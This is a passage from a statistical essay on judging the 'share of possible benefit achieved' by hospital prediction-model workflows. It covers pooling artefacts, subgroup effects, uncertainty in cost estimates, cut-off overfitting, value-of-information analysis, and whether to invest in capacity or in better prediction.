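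The other 500 flagged patients include only 35 cases, so treating them would lose 115 units. The optimistic case includes this loss, but the shortage of places prevents it in practice. Measured against the optimistic gain at the best cut-off, 680 units, the same workflow scores 82 per cent. The 126 per cent is therefore a sign that the cut-off is wrong, and the hospital should correct it before hiring anyone. Hiring enough staff to treat all 600 flagged patients at the current cut-off would reduce the gain.

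A workflow can also exceed 100 per cent because its staff have good judgement. If doctors reviewed the usual 200 flags and treated 76 of the 80 cases but only 40 of the 120 non-cases, they would gain 720 units, or 106 per cent of what acting on every flag would gain. The extra 6 points are a real benefit that the doctors add to the model. If the percentage is meant to measure losses from a lack of staff, the optimistic case should include the same judgement, as it does in the artery-disease simulation.

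### Two departments that both score 100 per cent

Suppose doctors at the invented hospital read only half of the alerts. Then 100 of the 200 flagged patients reach the clinic, which has 100 places, and the hospital gains 340 units. Its score depends on which limits the analyst removes in the optimistic case.

| Limits removed in the optimistic case | Possible gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
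| Unread alerts | 340 | 100% |
| Shortage of places | 340 | 100% |
| Both | 680 | 50% |

The team that manages the alerts could calculate the best case with only the first limit removed, and the clinic could calculate it with only the second removed. Both would correctly report 100 per cent, because neither change would help by itself. But a director who saw the two reports would conclude that nothing needed fixing, even though making both changes would double the benefit.

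This is how the artery workflow could score 32 per cent against a ceiling that removes every limit and 96 per cent against one that keeps the specialist's schedule. An analyst can prevent this confusion by listing the limits that the ceiling removes and using the same list in every comparison. A ceiling that keeps some limits can still be useful, but it needs its own name, such as "what the present clinic could do if doctors read every alert".

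### Ninety per cent of very little

If one programme achieves 90 per cent of a possible 50 units and another achieves 30 per cent of a possible 1,000, the first gains 45 units and the second 300. The second also has 700 units left to recover, compared with 5 for the first. A manager who ranked the two by percentage would therefore reward the wrong programme. The percentage leaves out both the gain per patient and the number of patients, so it would not show that the heart-attack tool Stanford's assessment team declined to recommend would have reached very few patients.

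When real programmes target different diseases, it may be hard to say which gain is larger. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues estimated the benefit of two models in UK Biobank, a large health study. In the most deprived fifth of people, using the lung-cancer model to choose whom to scan would do as much good as preventing 5 cases of lung cancer per 10,000 people. Among Asian people, using a diabetes model to choose whom to refer to a prevention programme would do as much good as preventing 55 cases of diabetes per 10,000. If the screening achieved 90 per cent of its benefit and the diabetes programme 30 per cent, the gains would be equivalent to preventing 4.5 cases of lung cancer and 16.5 cases of diabetes per 10,000.

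Lung cancer is usually far worse than diabetes, so the screening might still do more good. The percentages cannot show which programme is more valuable, because they are calculated without valuing both diseases in the same unit.

### Averages across hospitals

A network with several hospitals can average their percentages or divide their total gain by their total possible benefit, and the two results can differ greatly. In the next table, most of the network's possible benefit shifts from one hospital to the other between two years, perhaps because a ward moved.

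| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Hospital B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Average of the two percentages | 55% | 60% |
| Total gain as a share of the total possible | 920 of 1,100 (84%) | 345 of 1,100 (31%) |

Both hospitals improved by 5 percentage points, yet the network's overall share fell by 53. The overall share is an average of the hospitals' shares, weighted by each hospital's optimistic gain. The sepsis competition pooled its hospitals the same way, which is why the third hospital had so little influence on the overall score.

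Both figures are correct. The average measures how well a typical hospital runs its workflow, while the overall share measures how much of the possible benefit the network achieved. That share was much lower in the second year. Publishing each hospital's two gains lets readers calculate either figure.

### A score that comes from the mix of patients

Pooling can even produce a good score from forecasts that contain no useful information. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two small islands, one warmer than the other, where nobody can predict the weather beyond knowing each island's usual range of temperatures. They simulated 40,000 days on each island, drawing both the temperature and the forecast at random from that island's range. The event being forecast was a temperature above zero.

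Such forecasts have no skill when scored on one island at a time. When Hamill and Juras pooled the islands, three common scores were positive, and they rose to nearly perfect as the islands' climates became very different. The scores used a single event rate for both islands as their baseline, so a forecast earned credit just for being warmer on the warm island. Pooling also made good and mediocre forecasts harder to tell apart, because both received this credit.

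The same thing can happen with relative utility. Suppose a hospital has two wards of 1,000 patients each. As usual, treating a case gains 10 units and treating a non-case loses 1. The model flags everybody in ward A and nobody in ward B.

| | Ward A | Ward B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Gain from treat none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from treat all | 980 | −780 | 200 |
| Gain from the model | 980 | 0 | 980 |
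| Gain from perfect prediction | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Relative utility | 0% | 0% | 43% |

In each ward, the model does exactly as well as the better default. It scores 43 per cent when the analyst pools the wards because the pooled calculation allows only one default for the whole hospital. If the hospital does treat both wards alike, it could gain a worthwhile 780 units by treating them differently, but it could do so without any software, by telling staff to treat everybody in ward A.

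Pooling does not cause this particular problem when the floor is treating nobody, because that gains zero in every ward. The model then scores 980 ÷ 2,000, or 49 per cent, but treating everybody in ward A would bring most of that gain without the model.

Pooling can raise the score a lot with real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of United States forecasts for more than 5 millimetres of rain in a day, using a score that should be 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a random one. The score was 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they split places into six groups by how often it rained that much, scored each group and averaged the results. They did not test relative economic value, but expected pooling to affect it too.

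They recommend scoring places with similar event rates together, or defining the event relative to what is normal for each place. This needs plenty of data because small groups give unreliable scores. A hospital can combine small wards more safely by adding up their gains, each measured from the ward's own better default, before dividing. In the example, this gives 0 ÷ 1,020, which is correctly zero.

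Hamill and Juras also suggest checking that a forecast with no skill scores zero. A hospital could do this with a dummy model that gives every patient the average risk for their ward. Any relative utility this model shows comes from the mix of patients.

### A group that gains nothing

An overall percentage can also hide a group of patients the model does not help. Suppose 800 of the invented patients belong to group X and 200 to group Y, and a tenth of each group are cases.

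| | Group X | Group Y | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Cases flagged | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Non-cases flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Optimistic gain | 680 | 0 | 680 |
| Achieved gain | 340 | 0 | 340 |
| Share achieved | 50% | No value | 50% |
| Share of perfect prediction | 43% | 0% | 34% |

In group Y, the harm of 40 needless treatments cancels the benefit of treating 4 cases. The overall share achieved is still 50 per cent, and doubling the staff would raise it to 100 per cent without benefiting group Y. Calculating the share separately for each group doesn't help much, because group Y's share is zero divided by zero. Comparing the model with perfect prediction shows the problem more clearly, because group Y could gain 200 units from a better model.

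A model can appear useful overall while harming every group. Hoessly gives an example in which a model beats both treating nobody and treating everybody, yet does worse than treating nobody among men and worse than treating everybody among women. Too few of the men it flags are cases, and too many of the women it doesn't flag are cases. Its predictions are well calibrated overall, so checking overall calibration would not reveal the problem.

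Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point out another difficulty with comparing groups. Treat none has a net benefit of zero in every group, although leaving everybody untreated hurts a group with more disease much more. They therefore propose a *subgroup net benefit*:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit

Here π is the group's event rate and λ is the proportion of the disease's harm that treatment removes. A group scores 1 if nobody in it gets the disease and 0 if everybody gets it and goes untreated. The whole population's score is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by group size.

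The next table gives scores for a model that predicts type 2 diabetes within five years. The scores are per 10,000 people and assume that the prevention programme cuts the risk by 58 per cent.

| Ethnic group | Treat none | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

This model used ethnicity as a predictor. A version without it underestimated the risk for Asian people, and their score was lower by 32 (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 49), so they would lose more than half of their gain. But only 2.1 per cent of the people in the study were Asian, so by a rough calculation this loss would reduce the whole population's gain by only about 8 per cent. Someone who looked only at the overall figure might think that leaving out ethnicity hardly mattered.

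Looking at how much each group gains is more useful than aiming for equal scores, because a gap can narrow when both groups do worse. Sending a random 5 per cent of people to the prevention programme narrowed the gap between white and Asian people by 25 points but made both groups worse off. A hospital could likewise equalise the share achieved in two groups by running the better workflow badly.

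Differences in what treatment is worth can also distort a pooled score. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) gives an example with groups of 100,000 people each, half of whom have the disease. The treatment threshold is the same in every group, but the groups value the outcomes differently. The model has the higher pooled net benefit (0.4693, against 0.4667 for treating everybody), but treating everybody has the higher total utility (183, against 182.98 for the model). Both differences are tiny, but the rankings differ because net benefit counts a treated case as 1 in every group, however much that person gains.

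The effect on the share achieved can be much larger. Suppose a workflow achieves 90 per cent of the possible net benefit in one group and 10 per cent in another, and the possible net benefit is the same in both. The pooled share is 50 per cent. If both the benefit and the harm of treatment are ten times as large in the second group, the threshold is unchanged, but the share of total utility is (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) ÷ (1 + 10), or 17 per cent. Dollar values can be left out of the percentage only if a unit of net benefit is worth the same for every patient.

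### What the ratio is good for

These problems rarely arise when an analyst studies one model, one set of patients and one fixed ceiling well above zero. The denominator is then constant, so ranking workflows by percentage gives the same order as ranking them by gain. Jung and colleagues used the percentage this way when they compared several obstacles with a single best case.

The ratio also helps when projects have no common unit. Callahan and colleagues suggest units such as hours of waiting and days in hospital, and a committee can't easily convert one to the other. But it can see that one workflow would deliver 80 per cent of the benefit its model makes possible and another only 30 per cent, and ask why the second would deliver less. The higher percentage doesn't show that the first project is the better investment.

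Wheatcroft has two further objections to skill scores, but they apply less to the share achieved. First, forecasters can rarely attain perfection, so a share of the perfect improvement overstates how much they could still improve. The optimistic ceiling does not require perfect prediction. Second, half of the possible improvement in a typical accuracy score need not be worth half as much to the forecast's users as the full improvement. Utility already measures what outcomes are worth, so half of the possible gain in utility is half of the benefit, provided the utilities are right.

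### What to print beside it

*The continuous net benefit* (2024) proposes a single number to summarize a whole decision curve. It recommends reporting that number alongside the curve, because an average can hide that different models are best at different thresholds. The share achieved likewise needs to be reported with the quantities used to calculate it. For the invented hospital, these fit in a short table.

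| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Patients and cases | 1,000 patients, 100 cases |
| Value of treating a case and a non-case | 10 and −1 |
| Patients flagged | 80 cases, 120 non-cases |
| Patients treated | 40 cases, 60 non-cases |
| Achieved gain over treat none | 340 |
| Optimistic gain | 680 |
| Limits removed in the optimistic case | Number of places |
| Gain from treat all | 100, or 10 within the 100 places |
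| Gain from perfect prediction | 1,000 |
| Achieved and optimistic gain in group X | 340 and 680 |
| Achieved and optimistic gain in group Y | 0 and 0 |
| Share achieved | 50% |

A real report should also give the period covered, the cut-off, and a margin of error for each gain. If the workflow runs at several hospitals, each hospital should have its own row, as each group has here.

Treating nobody has a gain of zero by definition, but an analyst who reports average utilities also has to report the average for treating nobody. Jung and colleagues left it out, so readers have to calculate the possible saving themselves.

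## How far can a percentage estimated before deployment be trusted?

Even a complete table of gains consists mostly of estimates made before anyone has acted on a flag. The Stanford forecast of about 65 per cent, for a workflow with realistic limits and no outpatient service, depends on four dollar values, 178 patients, a trial from the early 2000s and guesses about how doctors and patients would behave.

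### Small errors in large totals

Jung and colleagues tested their dollar values by moving each one up or down by 10 per cent and finding the best average utility for each of the 16 combinations. The results ranged from −$15,800 to −$19,300 per patient, about 10 per cent either side of the −$17,701 for the published values. The model's benefit is much more sensitive to these changes, because it comes from the differences between the four values, while most of the $17,701 is health spending that the model cannot affect.

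A suitable patient costs $28,613 with a conversation and $37,085 without one, so the conversation saves $8,472. If the first cost were 10 per cent higher and the second 10 per cent lower, the saving would be only $1,902. If both errors went the other way, it would be $15,042. In general, when each of two totals could be wrong by a given percentage, the difference between them could be wrong by

percentage error × (sum of the totals) ÷ (difference between the totals)

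which is 10 per cent × 65,698 ÷ 8,472, or 78 per cent. For the loss from a needless conversation, the same calculation gives 80 per cent.

| Change to the published costs | Gain from a useful conversation | Loss from a needless one | Treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8,472 | $3,324 | 28% |
| All four costs 10% higher | $9,319 | $3,656 | 28% |
| Gain 10% lower, loss 10% higher | $7,625 | $3,656 | 32% |
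| Each cost 10% off, lowering the threshold as far as possible | $15,042 | $662 | 4% |
| Each cost 10% off, raising the threshold as far as possible | $1,902 | $5,986 | 76% |

The last two rows lead to opposite advice. Talking to every patient would save about $3,900 per admission with a threshold of 4 per cent, but lose about $3,700 with a threshold of 76 per cent. Jung and colleagues reported the change in average utility, but not the change in the share achieved.

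These two rows probably exaggerate the problem. They assume that the costs with and without a conversation are wrong in opposite directions, but the researchers calculated one from the other by subtracting the saving found in the trial. A mistake in the inflation adjustment would change the gain from a useful conversation and the loss from a needless one by the same proportion, so the threshold and the share achieved would stay the same. It makes more sense to vary the saving itself, and by more than 10 per cent, because the trial's registry record implies a saving about a third smaller than the one the study used.

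The share achieved can vary much less than the threshold. When the invented hospital treats the patients at highest risk first, increasing the harm of treating a non-case fivefold, from 0.4 units to 2, raises the share only from 78 to 93 per cent. The optimistic gain falls from 752 units to 560. An analyst can therefore be fairly sure of the percentage without knowing how much benefit it represents.

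### 178 patients, however many simulated days

The 5,000 simulated days at Stanford contain about 47,000 admissions, but these are copies of the same 178 patients, each appearing about 264 times. Simulating more days would reduce chance differences between runs, but it would not show how the results might have differed if the nurse had reviewed the charts of 178 other patients.

Statisticians usually estimate this kind of error with a *bootstrap*. The analyst draws 178 patients at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and redoes the whole calculation. After thousands of draws, the middle 95 per cent of the results give a confidence interval. If the best cut-off finds 70 per cent of suitable patients, a rough calculation puts the Stanford saving, estimated at $1,373 per patient, between $800 and $1,900, even if the dollar values are exactly right.

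The analyst has to calculate the numerator and denominator of the share achieved from the same draw. Suppose one draw from the invented hospital's patients includes 88 flagged cases and another includes 72, each with the usual 120 flagged non-cases. The optimistic gains are 760 and 600 units. With places for half of the flagged patients, filled at random, the achieved gains are 380 and 300 units, so the share is 50 per cent in both draws. Taking the numerator from one draw and the denominator from the other would give 63 or 39 per cent.

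When staff treat the highest risks first, the invented hospital achieves 82 per cent of the possible benefit. The 95 per cent interval is roughly 71 to 94 per cent if the analyst resamples the two gains together, but 52 to 112 per cent if the analyst treats them as independent.

### The best cut-off is partly luck

Choosing the cut-off that does best in a sample makes the result look too good. Suppose two cut-offs would each gain 600 units in the long run, and a small study is equally likely to estimate each gain as 550 or 650. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate will be 650 three times out of four. The higher estimate therefore averages 625, although the true gain is 600 for both cut-offs. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) calls this the optimizer's curse and relates it to overfitting.

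Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the effect with real data. They combined 100 studies of a depression questionnaire and treated the 44,503 participants as the whole population. They then drew 1,000 small studies from it at each of several sample sizes and used the Youden index to choose the best cut-off in each study. The studies overstated the proportion of cases found by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants and 4.9 points with 200. The estimated false-positive rate was within a point of the true value.

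The Stanford sample has close to 200 patients. If its best cut-off overstated the proportion of suitable patients found by 4.9 points, the estimated saving would be about $120 per patient too high, or 9 per cent of the total. The error may be smaller, because the Stanford sample had 52 cases, while a typical sample of 200 from the depression data would have only about 20. Jung and colleagues also smoothed the utilities across cut-offs before choosing the highest, which makes it less likely that they chose a cut-off that scored well by chance.

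A larger sample usually helps, but less so when events are rare. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) studies a useless model scored by F1, a measure that combines the proportion of flags that are correct with the proportion of cases found. Flagging everybody is the best policy by this measure, but in a sample, a cut-off that flags only the highest-scoring person can look better by luck. If 1 per cent of people are cases, the chance of this stays the same as the sample grows, until it has about 9,900 people.

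Choosing the best cut-off inflates both gains, so its effect on the share achieved is harder to predict. The share doesn't change if both gains are inflated by the same proportion, but the proportions may differ if the analyst picks a new cut-off for every staffing level, as Jung and colleagues did. One remedy is cross-validation, which means repeatedly choosing the cut-off on some of the patients and scoring it on the others. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* points out that researchers who correct a model's AUROC for overfitting often forget to correct its net benefit.

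### When more data would be worth collecting

Data from more patients would make all these estimates more precise, but that is useful only if it could change a decision. *Value-of-information analysis* estimates how much better the decision would be, on average, with better data. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson, 2022) first applied it to developing a model, to estimate how much net benefit the correct predictions would add. *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) then applied it to testing a finished model on new patients.

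Their example is a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They assumed that a risk above 2 per cent justifies more aggressive clot-dissolving treatment. In a sample of 500 patients from the United States, using the model had a net benefit of 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for treating everybody. For each of 10,000 bootstrap samples, the researchers then worked out which policy would be best if that sample were the truth.

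| Draw | Use the model | Treat all | Best policy | Its net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0830 | 0.0801 | Use the model | 0.0830 |
| 2 | 0.0936 | 0.1010 | Treat all | 0.1010 |
| 3 | 0.0787 | 0.0784 | Use the model | 0.0787 |
| Average of all 10,000 | 0.0694 | 0.0674 | Use the model in 76% of draws | 0.0699 |

A hospital that always used the model would get 0.0694 on average. A hospital that knew the truth could switch to treating everybody whenever that was better, and would get 0.0699. The difference of 0.0005 is the *expected value of perfect information*. Across the 800,000 heart attacks a year in the United States, this equals correctly treating 400 more patients who would otherwise die, or avoiding 19,600 unnecessary treatments.

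No study provides perfect information, so *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2025) calculates the value of a study of a given size. Testing the heart-attack model on 1,000 more patients would provide about 80 per cent of the value of perfect information, and testing it on more than 4,000 would add little.

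These values are also uncertain. The 2025 study estimated the value of perfect information at 0.00125, two and a half times the earlier figure, although both studies used 500 patients, of whom 43 died. At the 2 per cent threshold, the model missed only two of those deaths. The later method starts from a neutral assumption equivalent to adding one more death found and one more missed. By a rough calculation, this removes nearly all of the model's lead over treating everybody. With the two policies that close, better data are more likely to change the choice between them.

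Choosing the best policy can take fewer patients than measuring a model's performance precisely. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many patients are needed to test a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will get worse. The conventional method required 1,056 patients, mainly to measure calibration precisely. The value-of-information method required considerably fewer. Someone who wants to publish the share of possible benefit achieved may still need the larger number, because they have to measure that share as well as choose a policy.

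The same reasoning could apply to a staffing decision. Suppose the invented hospital could open 100 more places at a cost equivalent to 300 units, and the extra gain is equally likely to be 240 or 440 units. Opening them would yield an average surplus of 40 units. If the hospital knew the true gain in advance, it would open the places only in the better case, for an average surplus of 70 units, so finding out is worth up to 30 units. If the gain were certain to be between 320 and 360 units, more data would have no value for this decision, because the gain would exceed the cost anywhere in that range.

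### Do decision curves need confidence intervals?

Statisticians disagree about this. Vickers, Van Calster and two colleagues argue against confidence intervals in a 2023 paper whose title also begins *Decision curve analysis*. They imagine a statistician who can take either of two buses to catch a train. One bus reaches the station on time on 70 per cent of trips and the other on 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The statistician should still take the first bus, since the only alternative is the one that looks worse. A doctor who has to decide tomorrow whether to order a biopsy is in the same position.

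They also show how much harm demanding statistical significance could do. In a hypothetical test on 600 men, the benefit of using a prostate cancer model rather than biopsying everybody is equivalent to about 9 fewer biopsies per 100 men at a threshold of 10 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for that benefit just includes zero. The study would need four or five times as many men to have a reasonable chance of excluding zero, and at a threshold of 5 per cent even 250,000 men would probably be too few. Other men would have needless biopsies while researchers recruited enough participants.

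Kerr and colleagues argued in a 2019 editorial that policy makers need some measure of uncertainty, especially when the current policy is to treat nobody. Vickers and colleagues agree that uncertainty matters, but think it should guide decisions about further research. They say nobody has shown a decision curve for which confidence intervals led to a better choice. They would rather report the probability that the model is the best policy, which is 76 per cent for the heart-attack model.

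The argument about the buses is convincing for a doctor choosing between policies that are both available and cost about the same. It is weaker for a hospital deciding whether to buy software, because the hospital can wait and net benefit leaves out the cost of integrating the model, which Callahan and colleagues put at more than $200,000. Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend choosing the highest net benefit only if implementation costs are comparable. A published share achieved is also an estimate of how much of the possible benefit a model delivers, and readers can't judge that estimate without knowing how far off it might be.

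### Do the patients at highest risk gain the most?

A confidence interval doesn't account for mistaken assumptions about cause and effect. Jung and colleagues assume that a conversation with any suitable patient produces the average saving found in a trial. Under this assumption, the patients at highest risk bring the largest expected saving because they are the most likely to be suitable.

That assumption is reasonable for a drug that prevents the same fraction of heart attacks at every level of risk. It is more doubtful for conversations about care near the end of life. A patient who will die within days has little future spending to save, and the most obviously ill patients may already have discussed their wishes.

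In the invented example, 60 of the 80 flagged cases are in the higher-risk half of the flags and the other 20 in the lower-risk half. In the next table, each group's gain from treatment varies, but the average stays at 10 units per case. The hospital treats the 100 patients at highest risk.

| Gain per case, higher-risk half | Gain per case, lower-risk half | Achieved gain | Optimistic gain | Share achieved |
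|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 560 | 680 | 82% |
| 8 | 16 | 440 | 680 | 65% |
| 12 | 4 | 680 | 680 | 100% |

These three situations look the same in a trial that reports only the average effect. In the second row, treating the highest-risk patients first is still the right order, since the 100 lower-risk patients would bring only 240 units. But the hospital could still gain those 240 units by adding places, which is twice the gain it expected. In the third row, more places would add nothing.

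### When a model estimates its own benefit

Levis and Ben-Michael recommend ranking people by how much they would gain, which requires an estimate of each person's gain. Using the same kind of estimate to measure how well the ranking works is risky. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) demonstrates this with the matching of refugees to cities, where places are also limited. A model predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each city, and an algorithm looks for the assignment with the most predicted jobs. Researchers have then used predicted chances to calculate how many more refugees would find work.

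The algorithm tends to choose cities where the prediction is too high. Bastani and colleagues simulated refugees for whom no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual method still gave estimated employment gains of around 60 per cent, similar to the 22 to 75 per cent in published studies of real refugees.

Evaluating the assignment with a second model, trained on separate data, doesn't solve the problem. Both models can make the same systematic mistake, for example because both are too simple or because both pull their estimates towards zero where data are scarce. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers published in *Management Science* in the past decade that estimated the benefit of a data-driven policy, and 53 of them relied on predicted outcomes to do so. These problems don't prove that matching refugees by algorithm is useless. After seeing the criticism, one of the teams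 behind the published studies developed estimates that do not depend on predicted outcomes to establish the gains.

The Stanford forecast is less prone to this error because a nurse, not the model, decided which patients were suitable. But nobody observed what a conversation saved for any of those 178 patients.

The best remedy, where possible, is data from a randomised trial. Suppose the invented hospital treated a random half of all 1,000 patients. About 100 of the 200 flagged patients would get treatment, and about 400 of the 800 others would not. These 500 patients would get what the model recommends, so their average outcome estimates the average if the hospital followed the model for everybody. The analyst doesn't have to guess how anyone would have fared with a different decision. This method is called *inverse probability weighting* because, in trials where some options are more likely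 than others, the analyst gives more weight to people who got an unlikely one. It becomes imprecise when there are many options, because few people get the recommended one (about a tenth of refugees, if they were assigned to ten cities with equal probability).

### Do flags change what doctors do?

A forecast also has to predict whether staff will act on the flags, and there are few trials to base this on. *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for advance care planning* (Arioz, Allsop and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 studies, of which 39 dealt with identifying patients who might benefit, but only 3 were randomised trials. The trial of prompts at nine cancer practices is valuable because it tested an algorithm's flags in working clinics.

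A prompt can change what doctors do without changing the intended outcome. In the 2024 *JAMA* trial, making a palliative care consultation the default more than doubled the share of patients who had one but did not shorten hospital stays. More than half of the patients still had no consultation, and about 38 per cent of the consultations would have happened anyway. A simulation that counted every completed consultation as a gain would have considerably overstated the programme's benefit.

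Doctors' willingness to act probably depends on how often the flags are right. *Can a 5-to-90-day Mortality Predictor Perform Consistently Across Time* (Handler, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that doctors at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, agreed with a good proportion of its mortality alerts and did more advance care planning. At the cut-off NYU Langone chose, 75 per cent of flags are correct, but the model finds only 4.6 per cent of the patients who die within 60 days. Handler and colleagues built their own model for OSF HealthCare, a hospital system based in Illinois, and tested two lower standards of precision.

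The next table applies the Stanford dollar figures to all three cut-offs, as if every flag led to a conversation and only patients who died within the model's time limit could benefit. The share of the gain from perfect prediction is then

proportion of deaths found × (1 − 0.39 × wrong flags per correct flag)

| Model and cut-off | Flags that are correct | Deaths found | Share of the gain from perfect prediction |
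|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Langone | 75% | 4.6% | 4% |
| OSF, higher cut-off | 44% | 12% | 6% |
| OSF, lower cut-off | 25% | 58% | −10% |

The last figure is negative because 25 per cent is below the Stanford threshold of 28 per cent. It is almost certainly too pessimistic, since patients who die later in the year could benefit too, and clinicians at OSF considered the number of false alarms acceptable. Still, the table shows why it is difficult to apply one hospital's acceptance rate to another. Doctors who accept most alerts when three in four are correct may well ignore them when only one in four is correct, even though the less accurate kind of system finds most of the patients.

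The model at OSF did about as well in 2021, during the pandemic, as in 2018. At the lower cut-off, it identified 58 per cent of deaths in 2018 and 59 per cent in 2021. But in 2018 it identified only 52 per cent of deaths among patients from outside metropolitan areas, so a forecast based on the whole system would have been too high for a rural hospital.

### Checking the forecast after launch

Jung and colleagues say that a prospective trial should ideally follow the simulation and the launch. A trial can measure the gain a hospital achieves, but calculating the share achieved also requires the optimistic gain, which a trial can't measure because no hospital operates without limits.

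A lottery for scarce places could supply both. Suppose the invented hospital divided its 200 flagged patients into a higher-risk and a lower-risk half and drew lots for 50 places in each. Comparing the winners with the losers would show the average gain from treatment per flagged patient in each half. If the forecast is right, that gain should be 5.6 units in the higher-risk half and 1.2 in the lower-risk half. With 100 patients in each half, the optimistic gain would be 560 + 120 = 680 units. Treating the highest risks first would achieve 560 of these, which would confirm the estimate of 82 per cent. If the higher-risk patients gained only 4.4 units each and the others 2.4, the true share would be 65 per cent.

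With only 50 patients in each group, chance could easily hide a difference of that size, so the hospital would have to repeat the lottery several times. Each round would gain 340 units on average, instead of the 560 from treating the patients at highest risk first. The hospital could reduce that loss by reserving most places for the patients at highest risk and drawing lots for the remaining places, but it would then need more rounds to get an equally precise answer.

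## Should the next investment go into a better model or into more capacity?

A hospital can work out the value of adding places if it knows how much the patients it turns away would gain from treatment. To plan its budget, it also needs to know the value of a better model, and the share of possible benefit achieved doesn't help much in comparing the two.

Suppose the invented hospital treats the 100 patients at highest risk, 60 of whom are cases, and so gains 560 of a possible 680 units. Adding 100 places would let it treat everyone flagged and gain another 120 units. Buying a model that puts 70 cases in the top 100 would gain another 110 units, because ten places would go to cases instead of non-cases, and each swap adds 10 units of benefit and avoids 1 unit of harm. If the new model also finds 90 cases among its 200 highest-risk patients, the optimistic gain rises to 90 × 10 − 110 = 790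 units.

| | Achieved gain | Optimistic gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 560 | 680 | 82% |
| 100 more places | 680 | 680 | 100% |
| Better model | 670 | 790 | 85% |

The better model and the new places bring nearly the same benefit, but the places raise the share of possible benefit achieved far more, because the better model also raises the best case. The share also leaves out prices. If the places cost the equivalent of 100 units and the model 20, the model is a much better purchase.

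Splitting the loss between the workflow (120 units here) and the model (320) gives the value of removing every workflow limit or every model error. A budget usually buys only a few more places or a slightly better model, so the split doesn't show which investment would gain more either.

### The prediction-access ratio

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proposed comparing small steps directly:

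prediction-access ratio = gain from a small increase in capacity ÷ gain from a small improvement in prediction

A ratio of 3 means the step in capacity adds three times as much benefit as the step in accuracy. Capacity is then the better purchase if its step costs less than three times as much as the accuracy step.

In Perdomo's simplest model, people's gains from treatment follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A service has places for a fraction α of people and gives them to those with the highest predicted gains. If the predictions have a correlation of γ with the true gains, the average benefit per person in the population is

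αμ + γσφ(z)

where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off the top α of a normal distribution, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. The first term is what the service would achieve by choosing people at random, and the second is what the predictions add.

Increasing α adds benefit at a rate of μ + γσz, and increasing γ adds it at a rate of σφ(z). When places are scarce, φ(z) is close to αz. If μ is also small compared with σ, then

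prediction-access ratio ≈ γ ÷ α

A model that explains 16 per cent of the variation in gains has γ = 0.4. The ratio is then about 8 with places for 5 per cent of people, and about 20 with places for 2 per cent. The exact figures, with μ = 0, are 6.4 and 17. Capacity has this advantage because a new place gives someone the whole benefit of treatment, while a better ranking can only change who gets the few existing places.

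When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a student graduates, the ratio rises even faster as places become scarcer. Perdomo concludes that such a service should usually expand until it has about as many places as people who would benefit, and only then improve its predictions.

These results apply to interventions that help most people who get them, such as vaccines, tutoring or cash. Perdomo excludes invasive medical examinations, which can harm people who don't need them. In the invented example, treating a non-case loses 1 unit, so an extra treatment place is worth nothing once the next patient's risk falls to the treatment threshold of 9 per cent.

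### German jobseekers

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, adapted the ratio to services that look for the people in greatest need. They measure benefit as the share of the worst-off whom the service screens, and assume that screening anyone else does no harm. They measure accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains.

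The next table applies their formula to a service looking for the worst-off 15 per cent of a population. Each figure compares one more percentage point of capacity with one more percentage point of R².

| R² of the present model | Capacity for 5% | Capacity for 15% | Capacity for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 15% | 6.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 14 | 3.9 | 1.5 |

Adding capacity gains more than improving accuracy in all but two cells, where the model is almost useless and the service already has a fair number of places. More generally, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that the ratio of the gain from capacity to the gain from accuracy is at least 1 when R² is between 15 and 85 per cent, the worst-off group is between 3 and 50 per cent of the population, and capacity is no larger than that group.

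They call prediction "a first and last-mile effort" because improving accuracy can also be worth more than adding capacity when the model is nearly perfect. With capacity for exactly 15 per cent of the population, their formula shows this last-mile advantage only when the model explains more than about 99 per cent of the variation.

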